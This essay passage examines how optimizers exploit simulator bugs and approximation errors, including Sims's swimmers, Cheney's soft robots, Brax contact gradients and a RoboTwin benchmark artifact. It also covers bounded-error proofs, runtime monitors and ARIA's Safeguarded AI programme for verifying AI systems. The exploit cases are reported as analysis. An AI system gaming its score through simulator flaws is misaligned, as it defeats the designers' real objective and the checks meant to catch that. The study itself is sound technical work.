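Other critics point to the rover *Perseverance*, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the landing software, but their guarantee covered the software's internal workings, not the landing. These critics expect that any guarantee about the physical world will apply only to a rough approximation of it, over a short time. They add that a proof about a machine describes its design, so somebody has to check that the physical machine matches it. A simulated robot arm has the same problem, because its joints have exactly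 the friction specified in the model file, while a real arm's friction may differ.

Defenders of the proposals reply that the critics demand too much of the model, since proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating the human body. This is a fair point, and it also applies to simulators, which have to be accurate only about things that affect the score. But an optimizer tends to make more things affect the score. In the hide-and-seek arena, for example, how a player could move while standing on a box did not matter until the seekers climbed onto one.

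Defenders also point out that no experiment has contradicted fundamental physics at everyday energies, so a model with almost no error exists in principle, but nobody can compute the grip of a robot hand from the behaviour of its particles. Because exact calculation would take too much computing power, engineers use separate approximations for friction, fluids and electronics, and rely on measurements to learn where each one works. Many simulators treat bodies as rigid for the same reason.

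A further reply is that a proof need not follow the motion step by step. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with the equation m·ẍ = −k·x. Its energy is E = ½mẋ² + ½kx², and the rate of change of the energy is

dE/dt = ẋ·(m·ẍ + k·x) = 0

The energy never changes, so the mass can never move farther than √(2E/k) from the middle, however long it swings. Two lines of algebra prove this for all time, which no simulation could do. But they prove it only for the equation. Friction in a real spring would only make the swings smaller, but a motor shaking the table could make them larger, and we can't tell from the algebra whether there is a motor.

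### What happens after the bug is fixed

These arguments show that correct code can still be wrong about the world, but not that an optimizer will exploit the error. Showing that requires looking at how an optimizer chooses solutions.

Let S now stand for the score that the simulator shows for a candidate design, and split it into three parts:

S = R + b + a

Here R is the real score, b is the gain from bugs and a is the gain from approximations. Together b and a make up the error that the earlier discussion of optimizers called e(x). Suppose the search has three candidates:

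| Candidate | R | b | a | S before the repair | S after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest design | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Bug exploit | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| Approximation exploit | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The bug exploit scores highest, at 9.1, until a programmer notices the absurd behaviour and fixes the bug. Its score then drops to 0.1, and the approximation exploit scores highest, at 3.2, compared with 2.1 for the honest design.

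The repair cut the gap between the winner's simulated and real scores from 9 to 3, but it raised the real score only from 0.1 to 0.2. A design that used no exploit would have scored 2. The approximation exploit was already in the simulator before the repair, but nobody saw it because another exploit scored higher.

The numbers are invented, and with some other numbers, fixing the bugs would have been enough. Once the bugs are fixed, the approximation exploit beats the honest design only if its advantage in a is larger than its disadvantage in R. Here the advantage is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 and the disadvantage is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If the developers improved the physical model so that every a shrank by the same proportion, the two designs would tie when the errors had fallen by about 38%. With any further improvement the honest design would win, even though the simulator could still overrate the exploit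 by almost 1.9.

A larger search increases the expected error in the winner's favour. Suppose a thousand designs are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the winner's error is then about 3.2σ in its favour, and with a million designs it is about 4.9σ. Errors in a real simulator are not independent, since similar designs tend to have similar errors, and an optimizer that improves its designs step by step can move towards designs with larger errors in their favour. Either way, the typical error on a handful of test cases is a poor guide to the error of the winning design.

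### How small the error has to be

There is a limit to the damage, however. Suppose that the simulated and real scores differ by at most ε for every candidate. If x* is again the simulator's winner and x° the truly best design, then

R(x*) ≥ S(x*) − ε ≥ S(x°) − ε ≥ R(x°) − 2ε

The outer steps apply the error bound, once to each design, and the middle step holds because x* has the highest simulated score. So the selected design is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If the search stops early at a design whose simulated score is δ below the highest available, the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

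Nobody can improve on the factor of two without knowing more about the errors. If two designs have real scores of 2 and 1.8 and ε is 0.1, the simulator may score both at 1.9. The optimizer might then keep the worse design and lose 0.2, which is exactly 2ε.

If ε were 0.1 for the three candidates in the table, the honest design would score at least 1.9 and neither of the others could score more than 0.3, so the honest design would win. Any ε below 0.9 would be enough, because the honest design is better than its nearest rival by 1.8. In the repaired simulator the largest error is 3, so the formula guarantees only a design within 6 of the best, which is useless when the best possible score is 2.

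An approximation is therefore harmful only where its error is large compared with the real differences between candidates. On the ramp, every permitted design had a real score of zero, so a creep of 0.75 m decided the result. If the designer had been choosing between working conveyor belts that moved boxes 50 m and 80 m, the same creep would have made no difference. Correct code still leaves an optimizer room for exploits, but not always plenty, because the amount depends on the task as well as the simulator.

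The formula requires ε to hold for every candidate the optimizer can reach. Measurements give the error only for the measured designs, and a proof about the code gives no value for it. Barwise made a more hopeful point about applied mathematics in general, that if the axioms are close to the facts and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will be close to the facts too.

Contact between solid bodies often changes abruptly, so a small modelling error can turn success into failure. If a gripper holds a mug weighing 3 newtons between two fingers and the real friction coefficient is 0.5, each finger can support half its squeezing force, so each must squeeze with at least 3 newtons. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.55, an error of 10%, a squeeze of 2.73 newtons is enough in simulation. An optimizer rewarded for gentle handling will settle at that value because it is the weakest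 grip that holds the simulated mug, and the real mug will fall.

A designer who knew that the coefficient was off by at most 10% could have prevented this by requiring friction 20% greater than the weight. The optimizer would then have chosen 3.27 newtons, and the mug would have stayed up.

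## The case that approximation error can be bounded and included in a proof

The designer of the mug gripper only needed to know that the simulator's friction coefficient was off by at most 10%. Some researchers think the same approach could work for much larger problems. In their view, a model can be wrong as long as its error has a known bound and the proof covers everything the real system could do within that bound.

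*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ambitious version of this. Hatfield-Dodds criticized the proposal for relying on an accurate world model, meaning a description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. But under the paper's definition, the model can be inexact, though it should overapproximate the relevant effects where feasible. An overapproximate model allows everything the real system can do, and usually some things it cannot.

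An ordinary simulator computes one next state. A nondeterministic model gives a set of possible next states without probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification for every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such models for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and understandably. They want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. An engineer who has measured the friction of a thousand mugs can assign probabilities to the friction of the next one, but if nobody knows how often the mugs will be greasy, that uncertainty is Knightian.

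Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, and Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At Level 3 human experts have fully audited the model, and at Level 4 there is a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning roughly that whatever the real system can do has a counterpart in the model. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. They place hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, which seems generous for physics simulators. Version B of the ramp is hand-built, but in every run its box moves on a slope where a real box stays still.

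### Adding a disturbance to the equation

Suppose the model's equation is x′ = f(x), where x is the state of the system and x′ is its rate of change. The method replaces this with a whole family of equations:

x′ = f(x) + d, with |d| ≤ δ

The disturbance d stands for everything the modeller left out. It can change from moment to moment, and the proof may assume only that its size never exceeds δ. If the real system's rate of change always stays within δ of f(x), the real system is a member of the family. A proof that every member is safe therefore covers the real system, even if nobody knows which member it is.

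A proof can account for bounded approximation error with only a small change to the controller. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a controller that sets the flow into a water tank and must never let it overflow. If the tank holds m litres and now contains x, and the controller will act again within s seconds, any flow up to (m − x)/s is safe. With 99 litres in a 100-litre tank and two seconds between decisions, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. In the model, the water level follows the chosen flow exactly. If the real flow could be 0.1 litres per second higher, the tank might contain 100.2 litres by the next decision. Subtracting a margin of δ = 0.1 from the limit restricts the controller to 0.4 litres per second, and the proof then holds for every real flow within that margin.

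The tank is easy because the controller measures the level every two seconds and the error has little time to grow. Over longer periods the growth matters a great deal. Let z be the distance between the real state and the model's exact solution, with both starting from the same point, and suppose that f changes by at most L for each unit of change in x. The distance then grows for two reasons. The disturbance adds up to δ per second, and because the two states now differ, f differs between them by up to L·z:

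z′ ≤ L·z + δ

Multiplying by e^(−Lt) and moving the first term across gives

(z·e^(−Lt))′ ≤ δ·e^(−Lt)

Integrating from 0 to T, with z = 0 at the start, and multiplying by e^(LT) then gives

z(T) ≤ (δ/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is 0.17 after one second and 14.7 after five. A tighter bound would require knowing more about f, because the error reaches this one exactly when the true system is x′ = x + d, with d fixed at 0.1, and the model omits d.

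Knowing more about f can give a much smaller bound, though. The equation x′ = −x + d also has L = 1, but its dynamics pull neighbouring states together. The distance then obeys z′ ≤ −z + δ and never exceeds 0.1, however long the system runs. The energy proof ignored the motor that might shake the spring's table, but the motor can be included as a disturbance in the same way. If the spring has some friction, a bounded shaking force can push the mass only a limited distance. Without friction, a force timed to add to every swing can make the swings grow without limit, so no bound can be proved.

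Control engineers have long had theorems for the favourable cases, and Doll and Shames (2026) have formalised some of them in a proof assistant in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. One is the small-gain theorem, which covers two subsystems that feed into each other. A subsystem's gain limits how much it amplifies its input. If the product of the two gains is below 1, disturbances cannot build up around the loop. For example, if both gains are 0.5 and disturbances of size 0.1 enter at both points, the signal going into either subsystem has size at most (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2. Doll and Shames warn that Lean checks theorems but does not guarantee that definitions are correct, so a small mistake in a definition can make a false statement provable.

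When the system has no such property, the alternative is to prove a weaker guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI system for a limited period, then stopping it or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. This makes the proof easier and gives the error less time to grow.

### The ramp with uncertain friction

In Version B of the ramp, the smoothed friction law let a box creep 0.75 m in 100 seconds. A more cautious model would treat the friction near rest as unknown. At speeds below 10 mm/s, friction could take any value up to μN in either direction, or up to 4.70 m/s² per unit mass. Above that speed, it would oppose the motion with the full 4.70 m/s², as before.

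The model now allows many possible motions. In one, the friction follows the smoothed law and the box creeps downhill at 7.5 mm/s, as in Version B. In another, the friction is 2.82 m/s² throughout, which balances the pull of gravity, and the box never moves. The claim "the box arrives at a mark 0.75 m down the ramp within 100 seconds" is true of the first motion but false of the second. A proof has to cover both, so the claim can't be proved. The same happens at every slope below 0.5, including the steep one where the simulated box travelled 4.9 m.

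Other claims can still be proved. A box moving downhill at 10 mm/s or more slows down at 1.9 m/s², and one moving uphill at such speeds slows down even faster, so a box that starts at rest never exceeds 10 mm/s and travels at most 1 m in 100 seconds. This bound is correct but rather weak, since the real box does not move at all. The model even includes motions in which friction pushes the box slowly uphill, because the modeller allowed friction to behave in ways that it could not on any real surface. Narrowing the uncertain range to 0.1 mm/s would reduce the distance limit to 1 cm, provided that real friction behaves as the model requires at all speeds above that.

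This suggests a different way to reward an optimizer. Let G(x) be the score that the proof guarantees for a design x, meaning the worst score over all the motions in the model. If the real system is among them, its score satisfies

R(x) ≥ G(x)

for every design, including the one the optimizer picks. An optimizer that maximizes G has no use for a motion that only the smoothed law produces, since G counts the least favourable motion. In the earlier 2ε result, a designer knew only that the winner was close to the best design. Here the designer also gets a minimum score for the winner. The price is that some good designs will look bad because the model includes misfortunes that would never happen to them.

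### Monitors derived from the proof

All of this fails if the real system's behaviour falls outside the family of equations. Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University has developed a way to detect this. Its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, handles hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with a computer's discrete decisions. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) reports that the soundness of its proofs rests on a core of under 2,000 lines of code, though it also calls outside programs for arithmetic. Researchers have used it on ground robots, railways and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

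Platzer acknowledges that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about systems the model doesn't describe. Relabelling a proven model of a bouncing ball as a car, for example, makes no car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because it assumes that a ball leaves the ground exactly as fast as it hit. From this assumption, Platzer proves that the ball never rises above its starting height. A ball dropped from 1 m lands at about 4.4 m/s, but a real one might leave the ground at 3.5 m/s. The proof then doesn't apply to it, even though it also stays below 1 m. The remedy is to let the rebound speed be anything from zero to the landing speed. This wider model includes real balls, and the height limit is still provable because no bounce adds energy.

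Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method uses the verified model to produce a runtime monitor, which checks that the observed behaviour still fits the model. At each sample, the monitor tests whether any motion in the model leads from the previous measurements to the latest ones. The theorem prover reduces this test to a formula in ordinary arithmetic in advance, so during operation the machine only has to fill in the numbers. In the exact version of the tank, a level of 99 litres and a flow of 0.5 litres per second should give 99.5 litres a second later, so a reading of 99.6 would fail the test.

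When a test fails, the system falls back to a simpler action that the verified model allows, such as closing the inlet valve. If the main controller chooses a forbidden command, the monitor catches it before it reaches the motors or valves, and the fallback replaces it. But if the physics departs from the model, the monitor can detect this only after the fact, from the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that the fallback preserves safety if it takes over where the departure began and the physics follows the model from then on.

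For this reason, monitoring the safety property alone is not enough. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a car that must keep at least a foot away from other cars. An alarm at one foot comes too late at speed, so the monitor has to compare the gap with the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, plus 2 m if the monitor checks every tenth of a second. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 m. If the monitor first detects the ice when the car starts braking 27 m from an obstacle, it will correctly report that the model is wrong, but too late to prevent a crash.

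Monitoring reduces the dependence on δ but does not remove it, because the real system's departure from the model between samples must still have a limit, and the fallback needs enough margin to cope with a departure of that size. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) state that guarantees are impossible if the real system might be infinitely far from the model. Without a known limit, their monitors still detect departures at the sampling times, but the fallback can offer only its best effort.

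Sensor error must also be bounded, so the 2018 version assumes that no sensor is faulty and that every reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. Comparing only neighbouring readings can miss slow drift, because each small change looks like sensor noise. After n steps, the true value may have drifted up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction. For a speed sensor accurate to 0.1 m/s, that is 2.2 m/s after ten steps. Keeping a running estimate of the values consistent with all past readings catches the drift sooner.

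Mitsch and Platzer tested some of these monitors in simulation. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, the water tank's monitor should have flagged about 6% of the steps it passed. The researchers introduced the departures from the model themselves, so these tests measure how well a monitor detects departures, but not how often real machines depart from their models.

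There is also a practical gap between a formula about real numbers and a program that runs on a chip. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) closed much of it with a chain of proofs from the model to machine code, and tried the result on commodity robot hardware. They say the remaining gap is whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check during operation. Their work thus uses proof to address implementation bugs in the monitoring code and measurement to address modelling approximations.

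### The change of direction at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to make such proofs practical on a larger scale. Dalrymple launched the £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Its original aim, set out in a thesis from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in physical systems under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's theory teams are to find ways to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of application.

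The programme has since changed course twice. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million from that phase into its toolkit, which would now cover software and hardware verification as well as the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

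ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to ARIA's programme page, the first-round projects will run to completion. One of them models pharmaceutical supply chains. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, keeps the original method for later use. It still calls for models that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. For physical systems, it describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with one proof covering all three together. The programme addresses cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027.

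ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so it isn't evidence that the method failed on physical systems. But it postpones the test that matters most for simulators. A firewall handles packets whose format people have defined exactly, and a proof about it needs no bound on friction. Even complete success with firewalls would provide little evidence about whether engineers can find a trustworthy δ for a robot hand.

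### Where the bound comes from

A proof takes δ as given, so its value has to be found by other means. For some approximations, it can be derived from theory. For example, an engineer who leaves out air resistance can calculate its maximum for an object of a given size below a given speed. For friction and contact, engineers mostly have to get δ from measurements, and they usually add a safety margin.

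Measurements support a weaker claim than the proof needs. Suppose engineers test 3,000 grips chosen at random and the model's error stays below δ in all of them. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the error exceeds δ in fewer than about one grip in a thousand. That may be good enough for a user who picks grips at random. But an optimizer that tries a million grips may find hundreds where the error exceeds δ, and it will keep one of them if that grip scores well.

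Dalrymple and colleagues propose a partial remedy for use in fundamental physics, which is to have the specification require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. Applied to a simulator, this rule would forbid any design whose motion might leave the range that engineers have tested, and the verifier would have to prove that the motion stays within it. An ordinary search has no such restriction. The rule does not help with gaps between tested states within the range unless the engineers also know how quickly the model's error can change from one state to the next, and that error can change very suddenly when hard objects touch.

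A bound can also go out of date, for instance when rubber fingertips wear smooth. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, whose good safety record in testing might stop being a reliable guide if other drivers became more aggressive around them.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a system proven safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is only 37%, so p has to be very small. The value of p also has to hold for the steps the system will actually take. An optimizer that looks for places where the model is wrong can make p much larger than it was in testing.

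Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model of the world. This does not seem to follow, because a robot can succeed by trying something, seeing what happens and correcting itself, which takes much less knowledge than an error bound that holds everywhere. They point out elsewhere that the rules of chess are far simpler than a good strategy for playing it, so a model may be easier to write than the behaviour it is used to check. This is true of chess, whose rules people invented, but nobody has a complete set of rules for friction.

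Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer who reads "friction within 10% of 0.5" knows what to measure. The same assumption is present in an ordinary simulator but is easy to overlook.

Even a correct bound may be too loose to use. On Version B's ramp, the smoothed friction changes so steeply near rest that L is about 470 per second. For a disturbance of 0.1 m/s², the general growth formula then allows an error of about 200 digits after one second. The disturbance would actually change the creep speed by only about 0.4 mm/s, because friction damps the motion. A proof that uses the damping would get close to the right answer, but a person or program has to find that proof, which takes real effort for more complicated machines. When Mitsch and Platzer added sensor error to a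 model of a robot avoiding obstacles, the monitor grew to nearly 11,000 arithmetic and logical operations, compared with 100 for the water tank.

Sometimes a cleverer proof can't help because the uncertainty itself is too large. Suppose the mug might be dry or greasy, with a friction coefficient anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Each finger then has to squeeze with 7.5 newtons to be certain of holding the 3-newton weight, instead of the 3 newtons that were enough at 0.5. A ceramic mug can withstand that, but a paper cup of the same weight that collapses at 6 newtons can't, so no fixed grip is provably safe for the cup. A gripper that tightened its hold whenever the cup began to slip might hold it, but proving this requires bounds on how quickly the gripper detects the slip and how far the cup falls in the meantime.

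## Telling a bug from an approximation

The three views lead to different repairs: correct the code, improve the physical model, or measure the error and leave a margin for it. An engineer has to know what kind of error caused the exploit to choose between them. The output alone rarely shows this. The block on the MathWorks forum, for example, slid for two separate reasons.

### Four checks

Four checks, roughly in order of cost, will sort many cases:

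1. Compare the code with its written equations. Take one moment of the run, put its positions, speeds and forces into the equations by hand, and see whether the program's next state follows. If it clearly doesn't, the code has a bug.
2. Refine the numerical settings. Halve the time step, let the contact solver make more sweeps, or store more digits. If the behaviour fades as the settings improve, it comes from numerical error.
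3. Run a second program that somebody else wrote from the same equations. If the behaviour appears in only one of them, at least one has a bug.
4. Compare the run with a measurement. If both programs follow the equations and the real system does something else, the physical model is wrong.

The two ramps give different results:

| Check | Version A (reversed sign) | Version B (smoothed friction) |
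|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of a sliding box against the equation | 7.5 m/s² instead of −1.9 | Agrees |
| Time step halved from 10 to 5 ms | Distance changes by 2 m in 38 km | Distance falls from 0.93 m to 0.75 m |
| Time step halved again | Distance changes by 1 m in 38 km | Distance stays at 0.75 m |
| ε and the time step both cut to a tenth | Still 38 km, even if the reversed law is smoothed | Distance falls to 0.075 m |
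| Second program from the same equations | Box stays put | Box creeps at the same speed |
| Real box | Stays put | Stays put |

In Version B, halving the time step removes the 0.18 m of numerical error but not the creep. Shrinking ε reduces the creep, but ε is part of the friction law, so changing it means choosing a different physical model. Neither change corrects the reversed sign. Measurements can't distinguish the two versions, because the real box behaves differently from both.

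The time step has to shrink along with ε. If an engineer cuts ε from 10 to 1 mm/s but leaves the step at 5 ms, the box's average speed nearly doubles instead of falling, from 7.5 to about 14 mm/s, because friction now changes direction over such a narrow range of speeds that each step jumps across it. Someone who tried only this would probably conclude that the smoothing was not to blame.

Each check also has practical difficulties. Comparing code with equations requires somebody to have written the equations down. Some manuals do, such as ArtiSynth's *Contact and Collision*, which describes a friction setting named "stictionCreep", so a user who sees a box creep can look up the reason. But the specification also includes the model file, which often replaces an object's true shape with a simpler one for detecting collisions. In *Object moves before tool comes into contact* (2025), felix.kong1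 reported that changing the two distances that control when a contact begins did not fix the problem. Someone who could not reproduce it suggested trying a different approximation of the objects' shapes. If the shapes were the cause, the program correctly simulated a collision between two simplified shapes that the user could not see.

Refining a simulator's settings can improve one of its outputs and make another worse. Some simulators also compute gradients, which an optimizer uses to predict how the result would change with each input. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) reports that realistic hard contacts need stiff settings, which make the gradients wrong, while softer settings widen the gap between simulation and reality. Letting the program adapt its time step improved the gradients substantially, which suggests that much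 of the error was numerical.

Independent programs for the same equations are uncommon. MuJoCo now has two implementations for hardware accelerators, one in JAX and one in Warp, so a user who sees suspicious behaviour in one can rerun it in the other by changing a few settings. If the behaviour disappears, one of the implementations probably has a bug. If it persists, a bug is still possible, because both programmers could have copied the same mistake from the same description.

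A second simulator is easier to find than a second implementation of the same model, but it usually solves different equations. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, considered testing simulators against each other and decided that it would not work. Two simulators may use different laws for how a soft material resists stretching, or different time-stepping rules, one of which loses energy while the other preserves it. Chaumont, Egli and Adami, in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, rebuilt Sims's system so that users could swap physics engines on the fly. A creature that walks in one engine and collapses in another is worth investigating, but the two engines may just model contact differently.

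Even two versions of the same simulator can give different results without a coding error. In the discussion *Performance differences between v1 and v2*, a user reported large discrepancies between versions of Google's Brax simulator. The person who replied suspected that the inertia values in the user's model made one of the newer methods unstable without careful tuning.

### Sims's swimmers

Whether some well-known cases are bugs or approximations remains disputed, even when everyone agrees on what happened. One is the Euler integration error in Sims's swimmers, which Lehman and colleagues call a bug. Euler integration worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors in fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly and used the resulting spurious energy to swim.

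The mass on a spring, whose exact energy never changes, shows why twitching paid. One explicit Euler step of length h changes the position to x + hẋ and the velocity to ẋ − hkx/m, so the new energy is

½m(ẋ − hkx/m)² + ½k(x + hẋ)² = E·(1 + kh²/m)

The program therefore adds a little energy at every step, and adds more when k/m is larger and the part swings faster. With a step of 1 ms, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, while one that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by 51 each second. A creature in water would lose some of that energy to drag, but plenty would remain to exploit.

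Halving the step to 0.5 ms cuts the factor of 51 to about 7, and further halving brings it towards 1, so this is numerical error by the second check. Sims's published system replaced the Euler method with a Runge-Kutta method that estimates its own error and adapts the step.

### Cheney's soft robots

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator saved computing time by estimating how small a time step each robot needed. The estimate treated robots with more cells as less stable, so the simulator gave large robots short steps and small robots long ones.

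The search then favoured robots with only a few cells. In one of the resulting long steps, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed them out with an upward force, which gave the robot energy it had not spent sinking in. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

The energy a cell can gain from sinking into the ground grows steeply with the time step. A cell moving down at 1 m/s can sink up to 1 mm in a 1 ms step and up to 10 mm in a 10 ms step. If the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, a cell at depth d receives ½kd² of energy, so the longer step can supply a hundred times as much.

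This is also numerical error, since a shorter step would reduce it. But a normal refinement test could easily have missed it, because an engineer would probably halve the step for a typical robot, see little change and approve the setting. The optimizer could choose the robot, and could therefore also change the step, which depended on the robot's size.

Cheney's team made three changes. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, which altered the physical model. They also raised the minimum size, which restricted the search, and adjusted the step calculation, which altered the algorithm. None of these changes corrected code that didn't match its design, at least as Lehman and colleagues describe it.

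### Brax and the timing of contact

In March 2023, a user complained on Google's page for Brax that its contact modelling produced unphysical behaviour and gradients, and blamed this for poor training results. Brax registered a contact only at the end of a time step, whereas real objects can touch at any moment within it. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem independently and list it as a bug. The developers replied to the user that contact modelling was "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators", which is closer to describing a shared approximation than to admitting a mistake.

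A ball and a wall show why both descriptions are reasonable. Suppose the ball starts at distance d from the wall and moves towards it at speed v, then bounces back at the same speed. After a time T long enough for the bounce, its true distance from the wall is

vT − d

If the ball starts 1 mm farther away, it arrives later and ends 1 mm closer to the wall, so the gradient with respect to d is −1.

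Now let a program move the ball in steps of length h and reverse its velocity at the end of the step in which it reaches the wall. If that happens after n steps out of N, the final distance is

d − n·vh + (N − n)·vh = d + (N − 2n)·vh

The position error is at most 2vh, which is 20 mm for a ball moving at 1 m/s with a 10 ms step. Halving the step halves this limit, so the position passes the refinement check as ordinary numerical error. But a small change in d normally leaves n the same, so the program's gradient is +1, which has the wrong sign, and shortening the step doesn't change it.

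An optimizer that follows this gradient will move the ball the wrong way. Comparing only final scores avoids this error, and the scores will be nearly right if the simulation's time step is short enough.

The documentation of Taichi, another simulator that computes gradients, describes a remedy in which the program calculates the exact time of impact and corrects the ball's position after the bounce. This changes the simulated motion only slightly but greatly improves the gradients. The documentation adds that the remedy does not solve every problem caused by collisions and time steps.

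Other simulators besides Brax have had trouble with gradients. *Differentiable Physics Simulations with Contacts* (2022) compared the gradients from several open-source simulators with exact answers worked out by hand. Some were wrong, and the simulators disagreed with each other. But a wrong gradient isn't necessarily a coding error. These simulators use different models of contact, and the ball's gradient is wrong even when the code works as intended.

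### What the specification promised

In all three cases, whether the error counts as a bug depends on what the specification promised:

| Case | A promise the program kept | A promise it would have broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Advance the motion with the Euler method | Add no energy that the muscles did not supply |
| Cheney's robots | Choose the time step from the number of cells | Keep every robot's cells out of the ground |
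| Brax | Check for contact at the end of each step | Return gradients that match the change in the true motion |

The middle column describes methods, and the right-hand column describes results. Nearly every exploit counts as an approximation if the specification lists only methods, and as a bug if it requires physically correct results. The accounts of these cases do not quote a specification that would settle the question, and a research simulator may never have had one.

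A useful compromise is to specify the method and add a few results that a test can check, such as a limit on unexplained energy. The swimmers and the soft robots would both have failed the energy test. But Version B of the ramp would have passed, because a box that creeps downhill loses potential energy to friction, as a sliding box should. To rule out the creep, someone would have to think to specify that a box on a gentle slope stays still.

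### A false contact in a robot benchmark

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced one error from a strange result to a single number in the code. They studied benchmarks, standard sets of simulated tasks for comparing robot policies (here, programs that turn camera images into robot movements). Most of their work used the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, which runs on NVIDIA's physics engine PhysX.

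In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happened between two frames.

Zhou and colleagues define a contact artifact as motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity can account for. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags objects that suddenly move too fast. On the can task, five robotics engineers agreed that 37 of 40 flagged events were physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flagged events were real artifacts, so the researchers relied on human review there.

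Artifacts were common in five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures did. Artifacts also occurred in the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object. On the can task, RoboTwin skipped 22 starting scenes because its demonstration had failed, and 16 of those demonstrations contained an artifact. The error therefore affected which scenes the benchmark used as well as the scores.

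#### Exact replay and single changes

To find the cause, the researchers needed to repeat an episode exactly and change one thing. SimuGuard rebuilds the starting scene and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step, because starting halfway through is not accurate enough. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* says that PhysX keeps internal contact information that it cannot save, so a run resumed during a contact may turn out differently. Zhou and colleagues saw such runs drift apart by millimetres to centimetres. Their replays from the start matched the recordings to the last digit in all 96 failed episodes they checked, a total of 2.42 million steps.

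They then changed one setting at a time. A change made at the start of an episode also rescued failures that had no artifact, so it said little about the cause. Instead, they switched each change on 0.1 seconds before the first artifact and left everything earlier identical. For the can task, which had 21 failures with an artifact, the results were:

| Change | Failures that became successes | Median peak speed of the can |
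|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1 m/s on how fast PhysX separates overlapping bodies | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver sweeps | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |

The speeds in this table also include 16 successful episodes with an artifact.

The extra sweeps are a refinement check. If the solver had stopped too early, more sweeps should have slowed the can. In a separate test that started with the can overlapping the basket, more sweeps raised the can's typical exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s. The solver was getting better at removing the overlap, so the researchers had to look for the source of the overlap.

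#### The threshold

At the moment of launch, PhysX typically reported that the can and the basket overlapped by 21.5 mm, although the can had moved less than a millimetre in that step. In 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces supposedly in contact were typically 15 mm apart when the step began. Removing 21.5 mm of overlap in 4 ms requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, which is close to the typical jump of 4.4 m/s.

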